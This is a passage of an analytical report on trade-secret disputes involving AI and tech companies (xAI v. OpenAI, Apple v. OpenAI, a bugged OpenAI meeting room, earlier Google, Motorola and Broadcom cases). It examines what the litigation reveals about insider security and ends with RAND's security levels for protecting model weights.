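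xAI wrote that Li's signed certificate led it to let him go "without any further investigation into his conduct". It is unusual for a company to volunteer this about itself. The reason is that xAI had also sued Li for fraud, and a fraud claim requires the victim to show that it believed the lie and acted on it. So its lawyers pleaded that xAI had relied on the certificate by "refraining from investigating him as an active threat". For the trade-secret claim, xAI needed to look careful. For the fraud claim, it needed to look trusting.

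xAI relied on Li's certificate, although his employment contract entitled it to ask for access to his personal systems to verify that he had deleted its files. xAI did not allege that it had asked for this access before 11 August. Google's investigator had made much the same mistake by relying on Ding's "self-deletion affidavit", since both statements came from the person with the most reason to lie.

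xAI's demand letter went out on the day it discovered the copying, which was prompt but may have been unwise. The files were in an account that only Li controlled, and xAI alleged that he changed its password that same day. When he later agreed to the forensic search, he gave xAI a list of passwords without that one. His lawyer told xAI that he didn't remember it. xAI also found other accounts that he had not disclosed, including some to which he had uploaded its material.

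A company in this position could instead first ask a court to freeze the account before the suspect knows. But a judge will want evidence, and xAI got a written admission by negotiating. Li also let xAI hold two laptops and his phone for part of the talks, but not look inside them. However, he kept control of the account for at least five weeks after the upload.

### What Li has said

If xAI described the handwritten admission accurately, it is strong evidence that Li copied files. It is weaker evidence that the files were trade secrets, because that is a legal conclusion and Li, an engineer with lawyers present, may not have chosen the words himself. Li had not responded publicly to the allegations by late September 2025 (Brittain, 2025, *Musk's xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets*).

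In court, Li's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order, but raised Li's right not to incriminate himself, because he was also facing a criminal investigation. Judge Rita Lin granted the order the same day, writing in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) that the evidence met the legal requirements. Her finding was provisional, and the defence had hardly contested it.

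Lin barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its files. He also could not discuss generative AI with their employees. She ordered him to answer xAI's questions in writing and under oath within seven days, and to sit for a deposition within ten. His answers could have revealed how he got the files past xAI's software. But Lin let him object to any part of the order that might incriminate him, and postponed deciding whether he had to comply anyway. Criminal prosecution produced the fullest account of Google's security in Ding's case, but the prospect of it gave Li a good reason to say nothing.

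The restraining order was due to expire on 7 October 2025 unless the court extended it. The suit does not seem to have gone to trial, and Lin's later rulings in the OpenAI case did not decide it.

### What xAI alleged against OpenAI

xAI alleged in September 2025 that OpenAI had hired three of its people in order to get its secrets. They were Li, another engineer named Jimmy Fraiture, and a senior finance executive whom xAI did not name. Each would have shown a different weakness in xAI's security.

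xAI alleged that Li gave OpenAI a presentation containing confidential information at an interview on 13 July. It also alleged that an OpenAI recruiter sent him a link to a "cloud storage location" the day before he copied the code. OpenAI replied that the presentation never took place, and that the link led to a folder of documents about pay and benefits, to which Li could not upload anything. It published the recruiter's emails to support this. Even on xAI's version, Li put the code in his own account and not in OpenAI's folder.

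According to Beck Reed Riden's summary, the amended complaint makes a more serious allegation, that Li used OpenAI's network to open the accounts holding the code and that OpenAI learned of this during his onboarding. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it withdrew his job offer and he never joined. He might have used the network on a visit, but nobody has established this.

Fraiture allegedly used a simpler method. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) summarises xAI's claim that he used AirDrop to send source code from his work laptop to a personal device on 31 July. AirDrop is an Apple feature that sends files wirelessly between nearby devices without needing the company's network, so software that monitors only that network would miss them. A company can turn AirDrop off on laptops that it manages. If the allegation is true, xAI had either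 left it on or failed to enforce a ban, and neither updates nor encryption would have prevented the transfer.

The finance executive had worked at xAI for only three months. xAI claimed that he had valuable knowledge of how it built and ran its data centres, and quoted him calling its data-centre team the company's "secret sauce". OpenAI pointed out that xAI had not accused him of downloading anything, though xAI's amended complaint alleged that he took its confidential plan for expanding the data centres. xAI also said that he swore when he refused to sign the leaving certificate. Such certificates are also limited because employees can refuse to sign them, though a refusal at least warns the company.

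OpenAI said he left because he would not tolerate unlawful activity at xAI, and because xAI never gave him the information he needed to do his job. OpenAI meant the second reason as a criticism of xAI's management, but it would count in favour of xAI's security. If xAI kept even senior finance staff short of information, it was restricting access rather strictly, at least in that department.

### What OpenAI said about xAI's security

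OpenAI (2025) came closest to challenging xAI's list of protections in October 2025, when it denied in its answer to the complaint that xAI's practices were "industry standard or industry leading". It alleged that xAI had employees use messaging apps on their personal phones for work and did not secure those phones. In some cases, it said, xAI kept sending company information to the phones of former employees who had tried to leave the channels.

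OpenAI was defending itself, and offered no evidence for this in the answer. But it had hired several former xAI employees, who would know how they had communicated at work, and the allegation is specific enough for xAI to disprove easily if it were false. OpenAI claimed no knowledge of most of the other protections, which makes its confidence about the phones slightly more believable. (It also admitted that its own recruiter sometimes messaged Fraiture on Signal, a private messaging app, though recruiting messages are less sensitive than source code.)

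If OpenAI was right, xAI conducted some of its confidential business where its software could not monitor it. Employees who left would not have to take confidential information with them, because the company would keep sending it to them.

### Why Judge Lin dismissed the case twice

OpenAI's motion to dismiss focused on whether OpenAI itself had misappropriated anything. Its lawyers could win without arguing about xAI's security.

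They argued that xAI had described only what its own employees did. A company does not misappropriate a secret just by hiring someone who stole it. The company must acquire, use or disclose the secret itself, though it can also be liable for what its employees do with the secret in their work. Li never worked at OpenAI, and xAI itself alleged that Fraiture deleted the code before he started there.

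California law made xAI's case harder. Some US courts will infer that an employee who moves to a similar job at a rival will inevitably use the former employer's secrets. California's courts refuse to, because this would effectively ban changing jobs, and the state does not enforce such bans. They also hold that possessing a secret is not by itself misappropriation, as Mondaq's *xAI v. OpenAI Motion to Dismiss Granted* explains.

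Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend its complaint. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, but she did not think this was enough to suggest that OpenAI had done anything wrong.

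xAI then asked for a six-month pause so that it could investigate. Lin refused, saying that it should have investigated sufficiently before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The request suggests how little xAI knew about what happened to its code after it left. Its monitoring could record an upload from a work laptop, but not what became of the files afterwards.

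xAI filed a new version in March, adding that OpenAI had encouraged a new hire to discuss his previous work. On 15 June Lin dismissed that too, and this time for good. Asking about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, she held, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. She also found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential, as Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports.

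Lin had to take xAI's factual allegations as true at that stage, so she was deciding what would follow if the files had left the company. Neither ruling therefore found that xAI's code was safe or that Li and Fraiture took nothing. She also didn't need to consider whether xAI had protected the files well.

The case therefore ended before anyone could test xAI's account of its security. In January, Lin had said she was leaning towards postponing discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions, until she had heard the motion (Daily Journal's *Federal judge weighs staying discovery in xAI suit against OpenAI* (2026)). In discovery and at trial, OpenAI's lawyers could have asked how often xAI reviewed its logs, whether anyone checked departing employees, and who else could access the whole code base. They could also have tried to prove their claim about the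 phones.

### How would anyone prove that OpenAI used the code?

If Lin had let xAI's case proceed, the company would have had to prove that its secrets ended up in OpenAI's products. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* discusses this requirement.

The owner of ordinary software can sometimes point to a suspiciously similar product as evidence of theft. In July 2025 Lin allowed the freight company Flexport to continue a suit against a rival, Freightmate AI. According to OpenAI's lawyers, Flexport alleged that a former employee had kept its secrets and that Freightmate had launched a product with functions similar to the stolen code. Similarity would be much less persuasive evidence for chatbots, because ChatGPT and Grok already did many of the same things before Li copied anything.

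The secrets also leave little trace in the finished model. If a rival copied xAI's method for filtering training data, its engineers could rewrite the method in their own code and use it to train a somewhat better model, whose weights would contain no recognisable piece of xAI's file. The rival could also say that its own researchers had the same idea. This would often be plausible, because researchers at different AI companies read the same papers and the companies hire one another's staff. xAI's founders came from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, among others.

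Copied weights would probably be easier to recognise than copied code or methods, since two copies of a model behave almost identically until one is retrained. Evidence that a rival used stolen code or methods would be in its code history, training records and internal messages. The owner needs discovery to get these, but it must first allege facts that make use or inducement plausible. A company whose code is stolen may therefore never find out whether the loss mattered, which is a good reason to spend more on preventing the upload than on suing afterwards.

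### The appeal and the legal fees

On 13 July 2026, xAI gave notice that it would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Hours later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs, arguing that the suit "should never have been filed". Apple had sued OpenAI over hardware secrets on 10 July.

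The court can award OpenAI its fees only if it finds that xAI brought the claim in bad faith, which xAI's two losses don't establish on their own. Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that xAI's real aim was to discourage its own employees from joining a rival. A ruling on this would concern xAI's motives and the basis for its accusations, so it would probably add little about how xAI protected its code. A successful appeal could add much more, because it would send the case back to Lin, where it could proceed to discovery.

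### Two similar suits

X Corp., the social media company that xAI owns, sued its former engineer Yao Yue in December 2025. It accused her of copying 6 million lines of source code to USB drives and using the code to start her own company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Sues Former Engineer Alleging Trade Secret Theft* (2025). X had fired her after she criticised Musk on social media.

In making this accusation, X conceded that an engineer could copy an enormous amount of code to a removable drive. Blocking USB storage is one of the oldest controls against insiders, and most operating systems support it. X may have had a reason to exempt her, since she ran the team that made its infrastructure more efficient, but then it should have monitored her drives more closely. The allegation concerns X's systems, not xAI's, but together the two companies have alleged losses through a cloud account,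 AirDrop and USB drives, none of which takes technical skill to use.

Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data, sued its competitor Mercor and a former Scale employee, Eugene Ling, in September 2025. Scale alleged that Ling had taken more than 100 confidential documents, including some about its strategy for particular customers. Mercor replied that Ling had old documents in a personal Google Drive, that Mercor had never opened them, and that it had offered to have him destroy them.

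Scale's allegation implies that its controls did not stop an employee from leaving with material about its customers. Ding also used personal Google Drive accounts to take material from Google, a much larger company with far more elaborate monitoring. The Scale documents were about its business rather than anyone's model, but its customers include the companies that build the most capable models. However good a developer's own controls are, the information a supplier holds about its projects depends on the supplier's controls for protection.

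## What did the 2026 cases involving Apple and OpenAI add?

Ding copied files in bulk while he worked at Google, and xAI accuses Li of doing the same at xAI. Two cases from 2026 concern other weaknesses. Apple alleges that an engineer could still open its files weeks after he left for OpenAI, and federal prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer hid a recorder in a room where executives met. Neither allegation has been proved.

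### The laptop, the bug and the colleague

On 10 July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products, and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Tan. Apple is not usually counted as a frontier developer, and the dispute is about consumer hardware, not AI models. The case is still relevant because every company that keeps secrets in cloud storage has to revoke people's access when they leave.

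Liu had worked on the iPhone's electronics for eight years when he left Apple on 22 January to join OpenAI. According to Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), he did not respond when Apple tried to arrange an exit interview and check that he had returned his devices. He allegedly kept at least one work laptop and told a colleague within hours of leaving that he still had "another computer". The laptop had previously passed the checks on who may connect to Apple's network.

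On about 9 February, Liu tried to open Apple's network storage, a cloud service, run by an outside firm, that held confidential engineering files. He got in, and allegedly told the colleague that this was "so funny". Apple blames a "rare, previously unknown authentication bug". Apple says that over several weeks, while developing hardware for OpenAI, he downloaded dozens of files, including a compilation of more than a thousand pages.

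Apple did not explain how the bug worked, but it complained that Liu failed to "delete the program that allowed the access", which suggests that an application on the laptop had stayed logged in. Cloud services commonly give a device a digital pass so that its user does not have to enter a password every time. When an employee leaves, the company has to cancel these passes as well as the account. If Liu's pass stayed active, Apple may have closed his account in the usual way and still left him with access.

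The colleague was Yu-Ting "Alyssa" Peng, who worked at Apple until 16 April and then joined OpenAI too. Apple alleges that she gave Liu frequent updates on confidential projects, that he used her work laptop after he had left, and that he coached her on copying files without attracting the security team's attention. Fixing the bug would not have stopped most of this, because Peng was allowed on the network and could tell Liu Apple's choice of supplier in a sentence.

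### How Apple found out

Apple wrote that it discovered Liu's conduct "through its own investigation", but gave no date. Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026) reports that Apple found the bug while investigating messages between Peng and Liu. Much of Apple's evidence consists of messages left on company laptops, so Apple seems to have benefited from the suspects' carelessness. Apple alleges that Liu saw the risk and told Peng to move to LINE, another messaging app. If they had used LINE from the start, Apple might have taken much longer to find the bug.

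The downloads apparently triggered no alert. This is harder to excuse than Google's failure to notice Ding's uploads. Google's software had to pick out one employee's transfers from millions of ordinary ones, whereas someone who has left the company has no good reason to download anything. A daily check of the storage logs against a list of recently departed employees would probably have caught Liu on the first day, whatever was in the files.

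Apple did use its server logs afterwards. In a footnote, it said that the bug had affected a "few other users", who did not appear to have accessed or stolen confidential information, and that it had fixed the bug quickly after learning of it. This is somewhat reassuring, but Apple was describing its own flaw and said it was still investigating.

The unreturned laptop should have been easier to deal with, because companies can lock or erase a missing laptop remotely, and Apple builds this feature into the computers it sells. Apple did not say in its complaint whether it had tried. Matthew Kohel, a lawyer quoted in *Apple’s trade secret attack on OpenAI to put onboarding hygiene, hardware product* (Biermann, 2026), blamed Apple for "failures in its asset recovery and identity management protocols", meaning how it gets equipment back and controls who can log in. But he also thought that the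 volume of alleged evidence strengthened Apple's case.

### Why Apple disclosed its own flaw

Apple had already fixed the bug and could probably have kept it quiet if it had not sued. But to sue, it had to allege that Liu obtained the files by improper means, and any judge would want to know how a former employee got access.

Apple also had to describe its protections. It wrote that it "disables and prohibits access to its network storage upon an employee's departure", but four pages later it described a former employee downloading files from that storage.

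Calling the bug "rare" and "previously unknown" helps Apple reconcile the two statements, because even a careful company can have a bug that nobody knew about. Failing to cancel a former employee's access, however, looks like negligence. Apple therefore had good reason to blame an unknown bug, and OpenAI had good reason to blame a failure to cancel access.

Apple was more confident about some allegations than others. It stated as fact that Liu downloaded the files, which it should be able to confirm from its logs. But it alleged only "on information and belief" that he used the storage to help Peng prepare for her OpenAI interview. Lawyers use this phrase for things they believe but cannot yet prove. Apple also admitted that it had "virtually no visibility" into what happened inside OpenAI, so its account is probably most reliable about its own systems.

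### OpenAI's reply

In *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), published on 3 August, OpenAI said that leftover access was "a common issue with Apple" because Apple failed to manage access properly when people left. As a result, it said, former employees could still have access to files they neither wanted nor knew about. OpenAI also said that Apple staff had asked Liu to help them find information, and it published some of the messages.

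According to the messages, a colleague was copying Liu's work files on Liu's last day and the next morning, first to a 64-gigabyte drive and then over AirDrop. The colleague planned to finish before pressing the "sad button" in Workday, a program for managing staff. If that button started the process of closing Liu's accounts, as seems likely, the timing depended on the same person who was copying the files.

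Some of the files were in Liu's iCloud account, apparently a personal one. The colleague stayed signed in to it for about a week after Liu left. Liu didn't mind, but he warned that messages about his new company might show up on the laptop, so this access also put OpenAI's information at risk.

The messages are weaker evidence against Apple's main allegation. Apple employees did ask Liu technical questions in January, February and March, until one of them called the conversation "highly irregular" and asked to leave it. But OpenAI published no messages from the days around 9 February, when Liu allegedly discovered that he could open the storage, and none of the published messages contains a request for him to download anything from it. In March he told his former colleagues which folder to look in, which he could have done from memory. OpenAI chose what to publish, so other messages may exist,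 but it had a strong reason to include any that helped its case.

OpenAI also claimed that Apple encouraged employees to use personal iCloud accounts for work, 9to5Mac reported. Apple responded in a filing quoted by 9to5Mac that the downloads at issue came from its third-party cloud storage, not from iCloud. This is a good answer about the downloads, but it doesn't address whether employees routinely kept confidential files in personal accounts, as Liu's messages suggest he did.

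The companies also disagree about a warning Apple sent in February. Apple alleged that OpenAI never responded, while OpenAI said that Apple's outside lawyer had emailed the wrong person. The emails OpenAI published partly support both accounts. On 23 February the lawyer wrote to OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, about former Apple employees keeping confidential information. He then accidentally sent Chang a second email, thanking him for a phone call that had been with one of those employees. Chang complained to Apple about the false claim of a call, and the lawyer apologised the next day, referring again to his original letter. The published emails include no reply from Chang about the letter's substance.

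OpenAI says that Apple did not raise the lawsuit's specific allegations at that time. A company that receives such a letter would still be wise to check what its new employees have brought with them. The date is awkward for Apple too, because two weeks after Liu allegedly gained access, Apple was already pursuing people who had left for OpenAI and could have checked whether any of them still had access.

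### Exit checks and interviews

Apple's other main target, Tang Tan, spent 24 years at the company and was vice president of product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch. He is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Apple alleges that he had an internal document, marked "Need to Know", describing the security checks that Apple makes when an employee leaves. OpenAI staff allegedly showed it to recruits before they resigned from Apple.

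According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI says Tan kept the document to help new hires comply with Apple's procedures. The same document could also help them evade those procedures. But more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and Apple can't expect all of them to forget its exit process. Exit checks should therefore work even on people who know about them. An automatic review of a departing employee's recent downloads would do this, because nobody can change what has already been logged.

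Apple also alleges that OpenAI advised recruits not to name their new employer, to avoid the "dreaded walk out". If Apple removes an employee immediately, the employee loses the two more weeks of access that the usual notice period would allow. Apple has not always removed departing employees immediately. Gurman (2026), in *OpenAI engineer’s ‘LOL’ moment set stage for legal fight with Apple*, reports that Tan gave notice in late 2023 and Apple let him stay until February 2024 to manage the transition. When the head of its smart-glasses work quit to join OpenAI in June 2026, Apple soon made him leave.

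Some of the alleged losses were of physical parts. Apple says that Tan and other interviewers asked candidates to bring batteries, circuit boards and other parts for "show and tell". One candidate said he was surprised that people had done so, because he didn't know they could take such things from the office. Apple makes its suppliers track confidential materials, down to the disposal of scrap from sensitive components, and has its own process for shipping prototypes. If engineers did carry parts to interviews, Apple controlled its suppliers' scrap more strictly than what its own employees took out of the office.

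Apple also says that OpenAI or its associates misled one of Apple's suppliers into thinking that Apple had agreed to let it use a secret metal-finishing technique for them. The supplier's contract forbade this, but a contract doesn't help much if the supplier believes it has permission. A call to Apple would presumably have cleared the matter up.

OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says that Apple is treating "ordinary job interviews" as theft.

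### Where the case stands

The case grew on 3 August, when Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. Apple asked for a preliminary injunction the same day. OpenAI asked Judge Edward Davila to dismiss the suit, arguing that Apple had not properly identified its trade secrets. Apple replied that OpenAI was raising disputes of fact, which the court should resolve after discovery (MacRumors, 2026). The motion to dismiss was still pending in mid-October.

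On 13 October Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents on a faster timetable. He called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. At a hearing the next day he said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction, though he said inspecting every device holding Apple's secrets sounded like a "huge ask" (Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026)).

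Davila never had to rule on the injunction request, because the two sides signed an agreement on 15 October. According to the Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026), the defendants agreed not to use Apple's confidential information, to preserve evidence, and to let Apple's expert inspect copies of the devices and accounts that held such information. Davila approved the agreement on 16 October and declared the request moot.

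Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) reports that Apple now says OpenAI has "been ordered" to stop using Apple's confidential information. This is accurate, since a judge signed the order, but a reader could easily mistake it for a finding that OpenAI had been using the information, and Davila has made no such finding.

Apple has already got further against OpenAI than xAI did, since Judge Lin dismissed xAI's suit before its claims could be tested in discovery. Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026) pointed out that discovery could force both companies to reveal how they protect confidential information. But the inspection concerns what reached OpenAI. It may show whether anyone there kept Apple's files, though it is less likely to show why Liu could get into Apple's storage. OpenAI's lawyers would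 have to ask Apple for that explanation, and they have good reason to, because the bug might help them argue that Apple's protections were inadequate.

### OpenAI's own missing files

Hours before the hearing on 14 October, OpenAI made its own accusation, telling the court that a former employee had sent "over a hundred highly confidential files" to personal accounts. The files allegedly included pictures of unreleased hardware, engineering and manufacturing data, and supplier information. The employee had come to OpenAI from Apple and returned to Apple after six months, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). OpenAI also said that the former employee presented its product plans to senior Apple executives.

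Apple said it had found no evidence to support this and accused OpenAI of trying to distract from the case against its own staff. The timing looks tactical, but OpenAI had been criticising Apple's handling of departing employees since August. It also probably wouldn't have admitted a similar problem unless it thought the accusation was worth the embarrassment.

OpenAI countersued on 27 November. Its claims are probably more relevant to AI security than Apple's, because OpenAI is a frontier developer. It alleges that an employee moved more than a hundred confidential files into personal accounts, much as Ding did at Google. According to OpenAI, the information reached Apple, so if OpenAI's software detected the transfers, it did so too late to prevent that. The files described a hardware device, so the allegation doesn't show whether the same person could have copied model weights.

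OpenAI also claims that Apple uses employment practices to "trap" people who leave, so that Apple can accuse almost any of them of theft. Apple denies the counterclaims. The argument serves OpenAI's interests, but it raises a real security problem. If a company's normal work practices leave confidential files in employees' personal accounts, nearly everyone who resigns will have some, and investigators will struggle to distinguish people who stole files from people who never deleted them.

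### The recorder in the conference room

The day before OpenAI told the court about its missing files, prosecutors made public a different breach at the company. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced charges against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. The dates come from the release, which summarises the criminal complaint.

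| Date in 2026 | Alleged or recorded event |
|---|---|
| About 28 September | Someone installs a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco |
| 30 September | OpenAI staff find it |
| 9 October | Federal authorities arrest Alfozan |
| 13 October | The court unseals the complaint, and Alfozan makes his first appearance |

The recorder was hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. Its contents were encrypted. Prosecutors call it "Recording Device 1", which suggests that the complaint describes at least one more.

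Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, not with stealing trade secrets. The case still belongs with the others because it gives an account, with dates, of physical security at a frontier developer and of how a breach there was discovered. That account may be less slanted in one respect, because prosecutors do not have to show that OpenAI took reasonable measures to protect its secrets and so have less need to praise its security.

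According to the complaint, meetings in the room often covered proprietary research, product plans and OpenAI's technical progress, as well as its dealings with governments and business partners. Data loss prevention software wouldn't help, because recording a conversation doesn't require moving a file. A thief couldn't get model weights this way, but a competitor or a foreign government might learn which research was working and what the company planned to do next, which would be hard to learn from code.

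Security cameras in the office showed Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery. He had no authority to enter it or join the meetings there. The footage helped investigators work out what had happened, as it did when Google found out who had been scanning Ding's badge, but the cameras did not keep the recorder out of the room. An engineer walking past a meeting room looks normal. Being near a room is also much weaker evidence than being inside it, so prosecutors will probably want more evidence at a trial.

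If Alfozan did plant the device, either the door was unlocked or he got past the lock. Most offices leave their meeting rooms open, but for a room where executives discuss unreleased research, a badge reader would be a cheap precaution and would also record who went in.

OpenAI found the device about two days after its installation, whereas xAI says it took 17 days to find Li's copying, and Google took 19 months. If the company regularly searches its executive rooms for recorders, the quick discovery is good evidence that the searches work. If somebody just happened to notice the toilet paper behind the television, the comparison makes OpenAI's security look better than it is.

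Finding the device within two days could have greatly reduced the harm. A recorder that only stores sound is useless until someone collects it, so OpenAI may have got to the recordings first. The quick discovery would have protected much less if the device could also transmit, or if there had been an earlier one.

Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes Alfozan as a former engineer on a product team, although the Justice Department called him an employee. Either way, he was an insider, and locks and guards at the entrance would not have kept him out.

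Officials presented the arrest as a matter of national security. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, spoke of protecting American intellectual property from "foreign threats", and the FBI's director, Kash Patel, said the recorder was meant to capture discussions of "super intelligence technology". The charge is much narrower, and prosecutors can prove it without showing that Alfozan worked for a foreign government, or even that the device recorded anything useful. Choosing a narrower charge may have been sensible after Ding was acquitted on the espionage counts.

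## Does winning in court mean the security was good?

The jury that convicted Ding must have accepted that Google took reasonable measures to protect at least some of its secrets, but this doesn't show that Google's security was good. Ding had signed an employment contract and a code of conduct, and neither stopped him. Fisher Phillips' *Google Engineer Who Stole AI Trade Secrets Gets Guilty Verdict*, a law firm's advice to employers, comes close to treating the verdict as proof of good security. The firm described the contract, the code and Google's security training, and wrote that "the court" had considered Google's practices reasonable, although the jury decided this.

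A company can win a trade-secret case by showing that it made a decent effort to protect its secrets, even if that effort would not have stopped a competent thief. Almost every case starts after the secrets have got out, so hardly any victim could win if courts required perfect protection. Courts sensibly require only reasonable measures, and what they consider reasonable varies with the information and the business.

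### What courts accept

Confidentiality agreements help a company a lot in showing that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. In *InteliClear v. ETC Global Holdings* (2020), the Ninth Circuit agreed that a software company had taken such measures because it had encrypted its source code, compiled it into a form that is hard for people to read, and made its customers agree to confidentiality. These measures protect the code from customers but would do little to stop an employee who works on the code every day from taking it. Midpage's summary of the ruling, *Inteliclear, LLC v. Etc Global Holdings*, lists an earlier Ninth Circuit case, *United States v. Chung* (2011), for the point that even oral confidentiality agreements can count.

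The standard of proof is higher in criminal cases, but prosecutors have met it. *Criminal Conviction Affirmed by Ninth Circuit for Trade Secret Theft* describes how a man named Zhang loaded secrets belonging to the chip company Marvell onto a laptop from its competitor Broadcom. The appeal judges held that there was enough evidence to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Marvell had taken reasonable measures to protect the secrets.

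When a defendant pleads guilty, the court may never test whether the company's security was reasonable, because a defendant who wants a plea deal has little reason to dispute it. An engineer named Kim copied more than 500 files from Broadcom's document repositories in the days before he left in July 2020. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced*, he acknowledged in his guilty plea that Broadcom had taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets, including keeping them in non-public repositories.

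The case of Hanjuan Jin, a software engineer at Motorola, shows how much can go wrong with security at a company that still wins in court. Judge Ruben Castillo set out the facts in *United States v. Hanjuan Jin* after a trial without a jury in 2011, so they are findings, not allegations. In February 2007 Jin was near the end of a year's medical leave and planning to join a Chinese telecommunications company. Motorola did not allow employees on medical leave to work, but she could still open 28 files on its file-sharing system.

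When she came to the office on 23 February, a guard stopped her, and a nurse twice refused to let her find her manager. This was good practice, but Motorola reactivated her badge that day, before anyone had reached the manager. On her first official day back, she copied more than 5,000 files to a hard drive and left after midnight with two large shopping bags. She then went back for an armful of documents.

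The next day she emailed her manager to say she was too ill to work and would volunteer to be laid off. She returned at ten that night and copied another 1,868 files.

None of this seems to have alerted Motorola in time. A customs officer doing random checks at Chicago's O'Hare airport stopped Jin as she boarded a flight to Beijing. She had declared $11,000 in cash but was carrying $31,252, so officers searched her bags and found the documents. Castillo convicted her of theft but acquitted her of economic espionage, the same split result as in Ding's case. To convict her of theft, he had to find that Motorola had taken reasonable measures.

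Companies can also lose for reasons unrelated to their security. Tien Shiah, a marketing manager at Broadcom, copied about 4,700 files and every work email to an external drive in August 2003, a few days before he left for Marvell. The *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* from the US District Court for the Central District of California is unflattering about Broadcom's precautions. Shiah spent a couple of minutes reading the confidentiality agreement before signing it. Broadcom never trained him on what was confidential, and the other employees who testified didn't remember any training either. The company's PowerPoint template put "Broadcom Proprietary and Confidential" on every page, whatever the page contained.

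Broadcom chose a lawyer to conduct Shiah's exit interview because the lawyer was still in the office on a Friday afternoon. He was meant to "scare the hell out of" Shiah. He told Shiah to get rid of Broadcom's documents but never asked whether Shiah had copied any. When Shiah asked what Broadcom considered a trade secret, the lawyer told him to consult an attorney.

Judge David Carter found Shiah not guilty, and Courthouse News reported his concern that the FBI had accepted Broadcom's investigation instead of doing its own. Lexplug's *United States v. Shiah*, a brief case summary, attributes the acquittal to a lack of proof of intent, but also mentions the judge's extensive criticism of Broadcom's lax security. The judges' findings suggest that both companies let an employee leave with thousands of files, though the verdicts alone might make it seem that only Motorola had good security.

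Juries in civil cases may soon get fuller guidance. Cooley's *Sedona Conference Publishes Model Jury Instructions on DTSA’s 10th Anniversary* (2026) describes model instructions, developed over three years, that cover reasonable measures among other topics. Better instructions should make verdicts more consistent, but jurors will still be deciding a legal question rather than whether the security was good.

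### What the expert could tell Ding's jury

Ding's lawyers wanted to call James Pooley, an intellectual property lawyer who advises on trade-secret litigation. Prosecutors asked Judge Chhabria to exclude him, and in December 2025 the judge partly agreed. According to MLex's *US partially wins bid to bar IP expert testimony* (2025), Chhabria allowed Pooley to discuss best practices for protecting trade secrets and the "tradeoffs companies have to consider" in designing their protections. He did not allow Pooley to give an opinion on Google's practices or what Google did after it learned about Ding's copying.

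So Pooley could tell the jury what companies in general ought to do, and Google's staff could tell it what Google did, but Pooley could not compare the two. The second exclusion also matters for anyone interested in security, because Google's response included leaving Ding with his laptop overnight. That is strong evidence of how well Google handled the incident, but very weak evidence of whether the documents were trade secrets when he copied them.

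Another judge in the same district gave Pooley more freedom in a civil case between two email security companies. In *Proofpoint, Inc. et al v. Vade Secure, Incorporated et al* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021), the judge let him testify that the evidence he had reviewed did not show that the plaintiffs had taken reasonable measures. The choice of judge can therefore affect how much independent criticism of a company's security reaches the public record.

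Some of Ding's jurors told Miller afterwards that they had based their verdict on the kind of information he took and the way he took it (*US jurors convict former Google engineer based on data taken*, 2026). Those are reasonable grounds for a conviction, but they don't show that Google's security was good. A weakness in its monitoring may even have helped to win the case, because getting round it made Ding look guilty.

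### A yardstick based on the attacker

Security specialists instead start by asking whom the protection would stop. In 2024, RAND published five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attacker that a developer should probably be able to withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
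| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

An insider may have no money or hacking skill, but insiders first appear at Level 3 because the company has already given them access. Ding needed only a laptop, a notes app and a free storage account. Presumably this is why Google's "Level 2+" adds measures against insiders.

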